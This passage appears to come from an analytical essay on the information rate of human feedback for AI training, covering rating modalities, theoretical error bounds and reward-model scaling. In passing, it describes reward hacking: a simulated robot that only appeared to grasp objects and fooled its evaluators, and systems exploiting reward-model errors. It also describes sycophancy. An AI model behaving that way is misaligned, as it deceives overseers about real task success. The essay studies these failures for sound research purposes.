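*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of reading and listening for AI feedback. The study used pairs of chatbot answers to 100 prompts. One group of raters read the answers, and another heard a speech program read them aloud. Both groups scored each answer on a slider from 1 to 100, then chose a winner or declared a tie. Listeners had to play each clip in full the first time.

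Listeners took 136 seconds to judge a pair, and readers took 79. Listeners spent some of the extra time scoring each clip's sound quality, which readers did not have to do. Listeners did not find the task harder. Both groups got faster with practice, but readers sped up more, which makes sense if the recording sets a minimum time that practice cannot reduce.

Listening did not make the scores less reliable. The correlation between individual raters was 0.31 for speech and 0.24 for text, a difference that could be due to chance. By the formula used earlier for repeated ratings, a score carries 0.27 bits about the raters' shared opinion for speech and 0.20 for text. Each pair has two scores, so the rates are roughly

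speech: 2 × 0.27 / 136 = 0.004 bits per second

text: 2 × 0.20 / 79 = 0.005 bits per second

If the two kinds of score were equally reliable, reading would provide 1.7 times as much information per second as listening.

Judgements from raters who read the answers would be a poor guide for training a voice assistant. Readers and listeners, with about nine raters per answer in each group, preferred the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts. At that rate, knowing which answer the readers preferred gives about 0.003 bits of information about which one the listeners preferred. Even 63% agreement, near the top of the margin of error, would give only 0.05 bits.

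Some of this disagreement must be noise, because the groups agreed more often when both had a strong preference. But in a statistical test, the effect of hearing an answer instead of reading it varied between prompts more than chance would explain. Answers that made sense only in light of the previous message were especially likely to be ranked differently by the two groups. If the goal is to learn which spoken answers people prefer, fast judgements of text may therefore mostly measure something else.

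Listening also seems to reduce the bias towards longer answers. They got higher scores in both groups, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers. This may be because listeners can't skim an answer or see its length at a glance. Both groups favoured whichever answer came second. A designer can reduce this bias by putting written answers side by side, but listeners have to hear one first. They went back to the first clip after hearing the second in 23% of trials.

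### Agreement about voices and music

Raters can also judge how speech sounds. In *GSRM* (2026), which introduces a reward model for speech, people scored how human a generated conversation sounded, and the correlation between raters was 0.53. That corresponds to 0.54 bits per score, twice the figure for ratings of the content of spoken answers, although the recordings and scoring methods differed. In the listening test in *TTSDS2* (2025), each person rated 30 single clips and made a series of comparisons in about 30 minutes, which suggests that each judgement takes roughly half a minute.

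People agree less about music. For *MusicRL* (2024), Cideron, Girgin and colleagues trained a music generator on 300,000 choices by its users. A user typed a description, received two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to the better one. The team kept only choices by users who had played both clips. When team members judged 156 of the pairs themselves, they agreed with the user 60% of the time.

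If both sides erred equally often, each was wrong 28% of the time and a choice carried 0.15 bits, or 0.004 bits per second over 40 seconds of listening. The sample was small, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 68%, which gives 0.03 to 0.28 bits per choice. The calculation also treats differences in taste as errors, so a choice may carry more information about what the user who made it wants than about what people in general want.

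The choices were still useful in aggregate. The reward model trained on them predicted 60% of the choices it had not seen, about as many as the team members did. In a separate evaluation, raters preferred the generator trained with this reward model over the original generator 74% of the time.

If everyone had played both clips to the end, 300,000 choices would have required about 3,300 hours of listening. But the users had asked for the music and presumably wanted to hear it anyway, so the only extra time they spent was in awarding the trophy. The low rate of feedback per second of listening matters much more when a developer pays people to listen.

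Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, paid people to say which of two clips had the better sound quality and which was better as music. Listeners could declare a tie on either question. The two answers were the same for 61% of pairs, so the second often added information, and it required no further listening unless people replayed the clips.

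Agreement is hard to judge from the reported figures. Three people judged each of 126 pairs, and a majority agreed on 88% of the musical judgements and 76% of the judgements of sound quality. They could choose A, B or a tie, so at least two of the three would give the same answer about 80% of the time if they all answered at random. If a majority meant any two matching answers, the result for sound quality is no better than chance.

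### Playing clips faster or cutting them short

Playing both 30-second clips at 1.5 times normal speed would shorten the comparison from 63 seconds to 43. The rater would provide more information per second as long as each comparison still provided at least 0.25 bits, down from 0.36, so the error rate could rise from 16% to almost 22%.

Nobody seems to have measured how faster playback affects preference ratings of AI speech or music. The nearest evidence is a follow-up by Broukhim and colleagues, who repeated their test on 30 prompts with other voices. One voice spoke at 200 words per minute, compared with 158 for the original, and the correlation between raters was almost the same (0.27 versus 0.29). The faster voice was also more expressive, which may have helped raters agree. Speeding up music would be riskier, because tempo is part of what the listener is judging.

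Shorter clips would save more time. If raters hear 10 seconds of each clip, a comparison takes 23 seconds, and the rate improves as long as raters err less than 29% of the time. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025) used 10-second clips, but I know of no study that tests how judgements change with clip length.

 

A short clip also hides faults that develop over time. Huang, Novack and colleagues note that generated music can lose coherence and change abruptly, which a listener may not notice in the first 10 seconds. Cideron and colleagues faced a similar problem because their generator produced 30 seconds of music, while users had judged only 20 seconds. They scored the first and last 20 seconds separately and averaged the two scores.

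*Music Arena* (2025), a website for comparing music generators, lets listeners play the clips in any order and for as long as they like. By contrast, the raters who supplied 20,000 comparisons for *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024) had to hear both spoken answers to the end. That rule wastes time when raters could choose after the first sentence, but it ensures that they hear any false claim in the last sentence.

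### Judging by touch

A person might use touch to judge a robot's handshake or the finish on something it has made. No one seems to have measured how long such judgements take or how well raters agree on them.

Older research suggests that evaluation by touch would be slow, because people have to explore an object one part at a time. Hrezo, in *Measuring Pointing Times of a Non-visual Haptic Interface*, cites a 1962 experiment by the psychologist James Gibson in which people identified unseen objects. They succeeded 29% of the time when the object was pressed against their skin and 74% when they could actively feel it. Hrezo also describes research in which people easily recognised everyday objects by touch but had great difficulty with raised line drawings of them. Printing an AI-generated picture in relief would therefore be a poor way to let a blind rater judge it.

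### Pointing by touch or sound

Researchers have also studied how well people can respond when they cannot see what they are doing, using versions of Fitts's task in which a vibration or a sound replaces the picture on the screen. These experiments measure movement towards a given target, and none of them involved feedback to an AI system.

Charoenchaimonkon, Janecek and colleagues (2010), in *A comparison of audio and tactile displays for non-visual target selection tasks*, had ten people point with a pen, guided by sight, sound or vibration. They did nearly as well with sound or vibration as with sight when pointing along a line, but on a flat surface they were significantly slower and made more errors without sight.

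The second dimension probably matters so much because it makes the search much longer. Suppose a person has to find a button 20 pixels wide by sliding a pointer until it vibrates. On a line of 400 pixels, they need to cover 400 pixels at most, but on a square of 400 by 400, they may need 20 sweeps of 400 pixels each, or 8,000 pixels in all. A person who can see the button avoids this search because they know where it is before they move their hand. A sound that indicates direction can provide some of the same information.

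Charoenchaimonkon and Janecek (2015) then tested 42 people with severe visual impairments in *Characterizing non-visual target acquisition tasks with the aid of a tactile display*. Fitts's law still predicted movement times well, but the average time exceeded 3 seconds, particularly for movements of more than 3 bits. A 3-bit movement that takes 3 seconds has a throughput of 1 bit per second. Distance affected the time more than target width did, although Fitts's formula gives them equal weight. A sudden bump at the edge of the target area let people find areas only 4 pixels wide. A grid of tactile reference points reduced misses but slowed movements.

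Hrezo's experiment gives a throughput for touch. Twelve people moved a joystick from side to side or back and forth until it vibrated, then pressed a button. They knew the direction but not the distance. The average movement took 2.16 seconds, and throughput was 1.4 bits per second. People missed 21.5% of the time, and counting each miss as zero bits lowers throughput to 1.1 bits per second. Many left the vibrating area and came back to make sure they had found it. The motor made a slight noise, so they may not have relied on touch alone.

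Reaching through the air by sound is even slower. *Using Fitts’ Law to Compare Sonification Guidance Methods for Target Reaching Without Vision* (Fons, Huet and colleagues, 2024) asked people to find invisible spheres with a fingertip. A sound rose in pitch as the finger's horizontal direction became more accurate and grew louder as the finger approached the sphere. A faint hiss meant the finger was at the right height. Throughput was 0.36 bits per second for six sighted people with their eyes closed and 0.35 for two people with visual impairments.

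In a second experiment, five sighted people used both this signal and a simpler one, in which pitch represented the horizontal and vertical error together. Fons and colleagues used the slopes of the fitted lines to calculate rates of 0.37 bits per second with separate signals and 0.20 with the combined one. People took an average of 8.1 seconds to reach a sphere with separate signals and 10.2 with the combined one. Dividing the average difficulty of 2.2 bits by these times gives closer rates, 0.27 and 0.21 bits per second. Keeping height separate probably helps because people can correct one error at a time.

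### Touch in addition to sight

Touch can help a little when people can also see. Akamatsu and MacKenzie (1996), in *Movement Characteristics Using a Mouse With Tactile and Force Feedback*, built a mouse with a small pin that pressed against the index finger while the cursor was on target. Twelve people used it with and without the pin:

| Guidance | Seconds per movement | Misses | Bits per second |
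|---|---|---|---|
| Sight and touch, mouse | 0.49 | 10.9% | 6.4 |
| Sight, mouse | 0.52 | 6.6% | 5.9 |
| Touch, joystick | 2.16 | 21.5% | 1.4 |
| Sound, finger in the air | 8.1 | not comparable | 0.27 |

The last two rows repeat Hrezo's results and those of Fons and colleagues. The rates are only roughly comparable because the mouse figures use effective widths and the figure for sound uses Fitts's original formula, which gives higher values.

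The pin made no significant difference until the cursor reached the target area, since it gave no signal before then. After that, people stopped and clicked sooner. For the smallest areas, however, misses rose from 8.3% to 19.0%. Akamatsu and MacKenzie suggest that the touch triggered a reflex that people could not cancel if the cursor slipped off. Throughput was higher despite the misses, but a designer of a feedback tool might reasonably prefer the slower, more accurate mouse.

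### Clicks and demonstrations without sight

These differences hardly matter for comparisons. A rater who has spent a minute listening to two clips would lose less than 2 seconds by using the vibrating joystick instead of a mouse. They would not need to point if they could press one key for each clip or answer aloud. A blind rater should therefore be able to give feedback on speech or music about as fast as a sighted one, although no study seems to have tested this.

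Demonstrations are different because they can consist entirely of guided movements. Suppose a demonstration requires twenty movements of 3 bits each. At the rates in the table, it would take about 10 seconds with a mouse and 43 with the joystick. It would take almost three and a half minutes if the movements were guided by sound, according to the line Fons and colleagues fitted. Someone steering a robot whose camera is blocked might be slowed similarly, though a real robot would add other difficulties.

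Many demonstrations also depend on the path between two points. In *Path Following in Non-Visual Conditions* (Del Piccolo, Rocchesso and Papetti, 2018), 30 blindfolded people traced curved paths 28 millimetres wide with a finger. While they stayed on the path, they received a sound, a vibration or both. Accuracy was similar in all three conditions, but people moved most slowly with vibration alone and tended to prefer sound. These signals relied on the correct path being stored in the computer beforehand. A robot learning from a demonstration has no such path to signal, so it would have to describe the surroundings and leave the person to choose the way.

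## Whether a narrow channel limits what AI systems can learn

A slow channel can carry a long message if it has enough time. A comparison of two chatbot answers carries only about 0.36 bits of information about what the rater wants, but developers can collect hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Two recent papers nevertheless argue that human feedback imposes a limit that more data cannot remove. One bases its argument on how little information each signal carries, and the other on the gap between what people approve of and what is best.

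### A lower bound on error

Cao starts from the two-step chain from target to judgement to signal, which carries no more information than its narrower step, and supposes that there are M possible targets, all equally likely, and so different that an action that suits one is a mistake for all the others. The learner receives a signal carrying I bits and has to guess the target. *Fano's inequality* gives a lower bound on how often it will be wrong. Imagine correcting the guess afterwards. It takes at most 1 bit to report whether the guess was right and, if it was wrong, at most log₂ M more bits to identify the right target. The uncertainty left after the signal, log₂ M − I, is therefore at most 1 + P(error) × log₂ M. Rearranging gives

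P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possible targets and one comparison, this is

1 − (0.36 + 1) / 10 = 0.864

so the learner is wrong at least 86% of the time. The real figure is even worse. A comparison has only two possible answers, so the learner can make at most two different guesses, which are right for at most 2 of the 1,024 targets. It must be wrong at least 99.8% of the time.

The bound is weaker when some mistakes are minor, because Cao multiplies the error rate by the smallest loss that a wrong guess can cause. Suppose a learner must find the correct order of ten answers, and the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. There are 3.6 million possible orders, so after one comparison the learner will almost certainly guess wrong. But a wrong guess may reverse only one of the 45 pairs, so the bound shows only that the loss is at least about 2%.

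### One target or many

Cao concludes that more samples cannot reduce the error if the capacity and the number of targets stay the same. Whether this is true depends on whether the samples are all about the same target.

Suppose the learner gets 100 comparisons with independent errors. These can carry up to 36 bits, although only 10 are needed to identify the target. Fano's formula now gives 1 − 37/10, which is negative, so it sets no lower bound on the learner's probability of error. A simple scheme numbers the targets from 0 to 1,023 in binary and uses each comparison to test one of the ten digits. If the rater errs 16% of the time, testing each digit ten times and taking the majority answer identifies the target about 93% of the time.

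Now suppose that 100 people each have their own target, and each gives one comparison. The comparisons still carry up to 36 bits in total, but there are 1,000 bits to learn, and one person's answer gives no information about another person's target. The 86% bound applies to each person, and adding another thousand people would not change it.

Cao's assumptions fit the second case. In the paper's definition of the task, the learner acts on a single signal, and a later lemma draws a new target for every label. The formula does not depend on the number of labels because each target gets only one. Extra labels could still teach the learner how to interpret the signals, but the bound already allows for a learner that interprets them perfectly. The theorem is sound, but it does not show that more labels are useless when the target stays the same.

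Most people dislike false claims in every answer, so labels about them add up across questions. But how much detail a person wants may change with each question. If it does, reducing the error on 1,024 equally likely targets to 10% would require at least 8 bits from the person each time, which would take 23 comparisons. Cao's bound also assumes that the context gives no clue to the target, whereas a user's request usually rules out most of the possibilities before they give any feedback.

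A single target can also be too complex to learn from any finite number of labels. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves this for cases where the set of possible reward functions allows infinitely many independent preferences. For m labels and a choice among k answers, the proof uses at least 4mk² pairs in which knowing one preference gives no information about the others. With 10,000 labels and two answers to choose from, that is 160,000 pairs, so the learner will probably face a pair that no rater has judged.

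Preferences about text are unlikely to be that independent. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) represents the possible answers as points in a network. Some links come from human comparisons, and others from pretraining, which has taught the reward model that certain answers are similar. The model can then follow a path between two answers to compare them, even if nobody has judged them. In the paper's method, raters compare answers that share the same opening, so that the answers form a tree. This method won 65% of the time on average against standard methods in three language tasks.

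### A permanent error floor

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, goes further and allows unlimited labels, unlimited computing power and perfect training. Even then, the paper argues, a system that learns only from people will keep making some avoidable errors. The theorem has three main assumptions:

1. All the information about the true goal reaches the learner through human feedback.
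2. Training finds the system that scores best by human feedback.
3. The system that scores best by human feedback is worse at the true goal than the best possible system, by at least some amount γ greater than zero.

The conclusion is that the trained system stays at least γ short of the best possible one. This follows almost directly from the second and third assumptions. If training leads to the system people approve of most, and that system falls short by γ, then so does the result of training. The proof mainly shows that approaching this optimum step by step does not lead to a better system. It does not show that γ is positive in practice, or how large it is.

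Rodriguez Dominguez gives six more versions of the result, each from a different branch of mathematics. Several include the same assumption in another form. The information-theoretic version compares the capacity of the feedback with the number of bits the target requires, so it raises the same question about repeated labels as Cao's bound.

The version for reinforcement learning from human feedback is false as stated. It implies a gap whenever people's bias differs between systems. Suppose three answers have true values of 1, 2 and 3, and people score them 2, 4 and 6. The bias differs for each answer, but the third is best on both scales, so training on the human scores still finds it.

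The causal version is more useful because it shows when labels must fail. If people respond identically to two situations, no number of responses can distinguish them. OpenAI's evaluators judged the simulated robot that only appeared to grasp an object as they would have judged a real grasp. If 30% of apparently successful grasps were fake, a learner relying on those evaluators would misjudge at least 30% of them, even with a million labels.

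*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion because it assumes that the learner has access to the true reward, which is a weighted sum of known features. If the training prompts cover those features well enough, the gap to the best possible system shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, so quadrupling the prompts roughly halves the gap. There is no floor because the feedback matches the true goal. The two results are compatible, but neither can determine how closely real raters' judgements match what they would want on reflection.

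### Noise and bias

Errors that vary randomly from one answer to the next are *noise*, while errors that consistently push answers in the same direction are *bias*. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes the permanent floor to noise, distorted preferences and the limits of what people can express. But if the target is fixed, noise averages out and does not contribute to the floor.

Suppose each rater picks the wrong answer in 16% of comparisons. In the first case, the raters make their mistakes independently. In the second, they all make the same mistakes, for instance because they all trust a confident tone. A majority vote then gives:

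| Raters per pair | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 7% | 16% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 16% |

If raters make errors independently, collecting nine answers instead of one raises the information about a pair from 0.36 bits to at least 0.94. The information stays at 0.36 bits if they all make the same errors, because the other eight answers repeat the first. Judged by agreement between raters, the second case would look better, since they would agree 100% of the time instead of 73%.

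Developers can sometimes reduce a known bias, for example by comparing answers of equal length or recruiting raters with different habits. Collecting more ratings from the same kind of rater will not reveal a bias that developers don't know about.

Unlimited feedback teaches a system what raters reliably prefer. Qiu and colleagues prove a version of this, in which the reward model's scores converge on those of an idealised human if its uncertainty falls to zero as comparisons accumulate. They also assume that raters' judgements scatter evenly around that human's, which rules out errors that raters share.

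Cao suggests that bias also becomes more harmful with heavy training. Once the learner has extracted the information about the target that the labels contain, further training can only fit the quirks of the feedback. This would help explain *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear.

### Evidence for a floor

Rodriguez Dominguez tested the idea on a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. Three small reward models were trained on 1,000 comparisons and then predicted people's choices in 300 others. A second condition combined their scores with a signal from a small language model, based on the probability that model assigned to each answer.

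| Reward model | Human feedback only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 39.9% | 45.8% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.3% | 44.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 44.1% | 46.5% |

Every figure in the table is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Reversing all of BERT-tiny's choices would have given 60%. With 300 pairs, a score that low is unlikely to be due to chance and suggests a problem with the set-up, such as labels in the wrong order. The improvement is also hard to interpret, because mixing in a random signal would also have moved all three scores towards 50%.

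Other results from the same dataset raise similar doubts. Reversing 40% of the human labels lowered BERT-tiny's accuracy only from 39.9% to 38.9%, which would be odd if the model had been learning much from them. Accuracy rose for all three models between 2,000 and 16,000 training comparisons but never reached 50%. At 8,000, all three did slightly better with human feedback alone. A floor would appear as accuracy that levels off above chance, which these experiments do not show.

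Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide better evidence on what more comparisons achieve. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The quality of the chosen answers kept rising, but more and more slowly. Their theory predicts that

gain ∝ √(min(log M, K))

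where M is now the number of comparisons and K measures how far training moves a system from its original behaviour. The predicted dependence on M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in their results. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by 40%.

The law reflects how rare exceptional answers are. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 answers is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9. Comparisons help the learner find the best answers, but it needs far more comparisons to find a slightly better one. During training, if K is much larger than the data can support, the system starts to exploit errors in the reward model, and real quality can fall.

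Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisy labels, 33.6% of which were wrong. Quality still followed nearly the same curve, as one would expect if noise averages out. The experiment could not detect the effects of human bias, because the same large reward model supplied the labels and scored the results.

### How many comparisons a target needs

In *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026), the number of comparisons depends on the difference in ability between a person and an AI system. An agent with more memory can tell apart many situations that an agent with little memory treats as the same. If one agent distinguishes five kinds of situation and the other only two, the first must send about log₂(5/2), or 1.3 bits, at each step to make its intentions clear. Below a critical rate, some misunderstandings are unavoidable, however well the agents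 design their messages.

Applied to human feedback, this gives

comparisons ≥ (log₂ Q_AI − log₂ Q_human) / 2 + a term that grows with log(1/ε)

where each Q is the number of kinds of situation that the agent can distinguish and ε is the error one is willing to accept. The division by 2 assumes that a comparison carries as much as 2 bits, which is possible only if raters also report how strong their preference is. If a system distinguished a million times as many situations as its rater, the first term would be 10 comparisons, or about 55 at 0.36 bits each.

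That is surprisingly few, but Nixon presents the formula as a guide to how the required communication grows, not as a way to calculate it for a real system. Nobody knows how to count the situations that a language model or a person can distinguish. The underlying rate is also per step, so the same amount of communication may be needed again for each new decision, as it is when the target keeps changing. Nixon's theorem is also about a more capable agent explaining itself to a less capable one, whereas feedback travels from the person to the system.

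A receiver that can predict most of a message needs to be sent only the rest, and this seems to be the part of the theory most relevant to training. In one simulated task, counting the situations gave an estimate of 1.43 bits per step, but 0.08 bits were enough when the agents behaved sensibly, because some situations were then much more likely than others.

### Selecting behaviour a model already has

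If a pretrained language model already produces the desired behaviour once in 1,000 attempts, feedback only has to pick out that behaviour, which takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. In principle, 28 comparisons could supply them. On this view, a narrow channel hardly limits what the model can learn, because it learned most of what it needs during pretraining.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measures the information a model still lacks for a task as the length of the shortest program that, given the model, reaches a certain score. If a program of 3 kilobytes is enough, the missing information is at most 24,000 bits. Raters could supply that much through comparisons in about 1,100 hours, at a minute per comparison, which is feasible for a company. But the paper also reports that models that had only been pretrained could need programs of megabytes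 or even gigabytes to reach their best scores, and that post-training reduced this by several orders of magnitude. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, far more than raters could supply through comparisons. Some of what post-training provides must therefore come from richer sources, such as demonstrations and automatic checks.

Experiments with very little data support the idea that training often selects existing abilities. In one, an update of 13 numbers raised a model's score on maths problems. In another, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), practice on a single problem substantially improved a model's mathematical reasoning. A model can learn almost no mathematics from one problem, so it must already have had the ability. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on a single problem works only in subjects where the model is already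 strong.

Feedback cannot select behaviour that never appears. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models that had to learn to switch methods after a failure. The models attempted each problem several times, and whether they learned a new action depended on the expected number of these groups of attempts in which it succeeded at least once. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and tries each of 7,500 such problems four times, about 30 groups will contain a success. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, there will probably be none, and even a rater who marks every attempt correctly will teach it nothing. Similarly, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that models gained more from reinforcement learning if they were already more likely to find the right answer within several attempts.

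*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making existing behaviour more reliable from creating a new ability. Following instructions, keeping to a format and adopting a style often fall into the first group. But the boundary can move during training. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), training in stages made it possible to solve some problems that the original model had never solved in testing. Each stage made successes more common, which gave the next stage something to reinforce.

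This suggests that a few thousand bits of human feedback may be enough to make a model polite or concise, since it has read plenty of polite and concise text. They may also be enough to make it avoid false claims that raters can recognise. They would not help it avoid false claims that raters miss, even if it could easily do so.

### Adding checks and AI assistance

Developers can supplement human feedback with other signals. If T is the target, F the human feedback and C an additional signal, the total information is

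I(T; F, C) = I(T; F) + I(T; C | F)

The last term is the information the additional signal adds about the target once the feedback is known. It is zero if the signal only repeats the feedback.

A program that checks answers can add a lot to human feedback because it can use facts the rater may have missed. Rodriguez Dominguez tested this on pairs of solutions to maths word problems, one correct and one incorrect. Scores from human feedback alone picked the correct solution 69.6% of the time, which corresponds to 0.11 bits per pair. Giving one quarter of the weight to an automatic check raised this to 86.8%, or 0.44 bits, and equal weights raised it to 98.3%. The check alone inevitably reached 100% because it compared each solution with the correct answer, so these gains show the value of having an answer key.

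A second test, on programming tasks, shows that a learner can fail to benefit from a good signal. Running the programs identified the correct one every time, while human feedback did so 48.1% of the time, both alone and when combined with the results of running the programs. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to how the scores were rescaled before averaging, which cancelled out the contribution from running the programs.

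Checks help only with the part of the target that they measure. Running a program can show whether it gives the right output, but not whether it is pleasant to use. If developers reward only correct output, they may get correct programs that are unpleasant to use.

Qiu and colleagues point out that developers justify using AI feedback by showing that it is close to human feedback. An AI judge trained on many people's ratings can reduce noise by supplying a typical rater's answer. If a rater errs 16% of the time and an AI judge errs independently 20% of the time, together they provide 0.52 bits per comparison, compared with 0.36 for the rater alone. If the judge has learned the raters' shared mistakes, it will repeat them, and the gain will be smaller or disappear.

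An AI judge's labels, like a reward model's scores, cannot contain more information about what people want than the judge has. The 300,000 labels in Aouad and colleagues' experiment could transfer one reward model's judgements to smaller models in great detail, but none of the labels contained anything about people that the reward model had failed to learn.

*Written principles* spread human judgement in a similar way. In two and a half minutes, someone can type 100 words about how a chatbot should behave. That is about 500 characters, or roughly 500 bits by Shannon's estimate. An AI judge can apply those words to a million answers, but its verdicts carry at most those 500 bits about what the writer wants, plus whatever the judge could already guess about the writer from its training. Writing principles can still be an excellent use of time, because a sentence such as "admit when you are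 unsure" applies to many cases and would take a rater many comparisons to convey. However, the writer has to rely on the judge to interpret the words as intended.

*AI critiques*, in which a model points out possible faults to the rater, can add information the rater would otherwise not use. In Xing's model of attention, raters choose the better answer only 55% of the time when a serious false claim is hidden in a footnote, which gives 0.007 bits per comparison. If a critique points out the claim, and checking it makes the rater ten times as responsive to the difference between the answers, the rater chooses correctly 88% of the time and the comparison carries 0.47 bits. This increase requires the rater to be able to verify the criticism. Raters who accept a criticism without checking it will be misled whenever the critic is wrong, and if many of them use the same critic, they will all make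 the same mistake.
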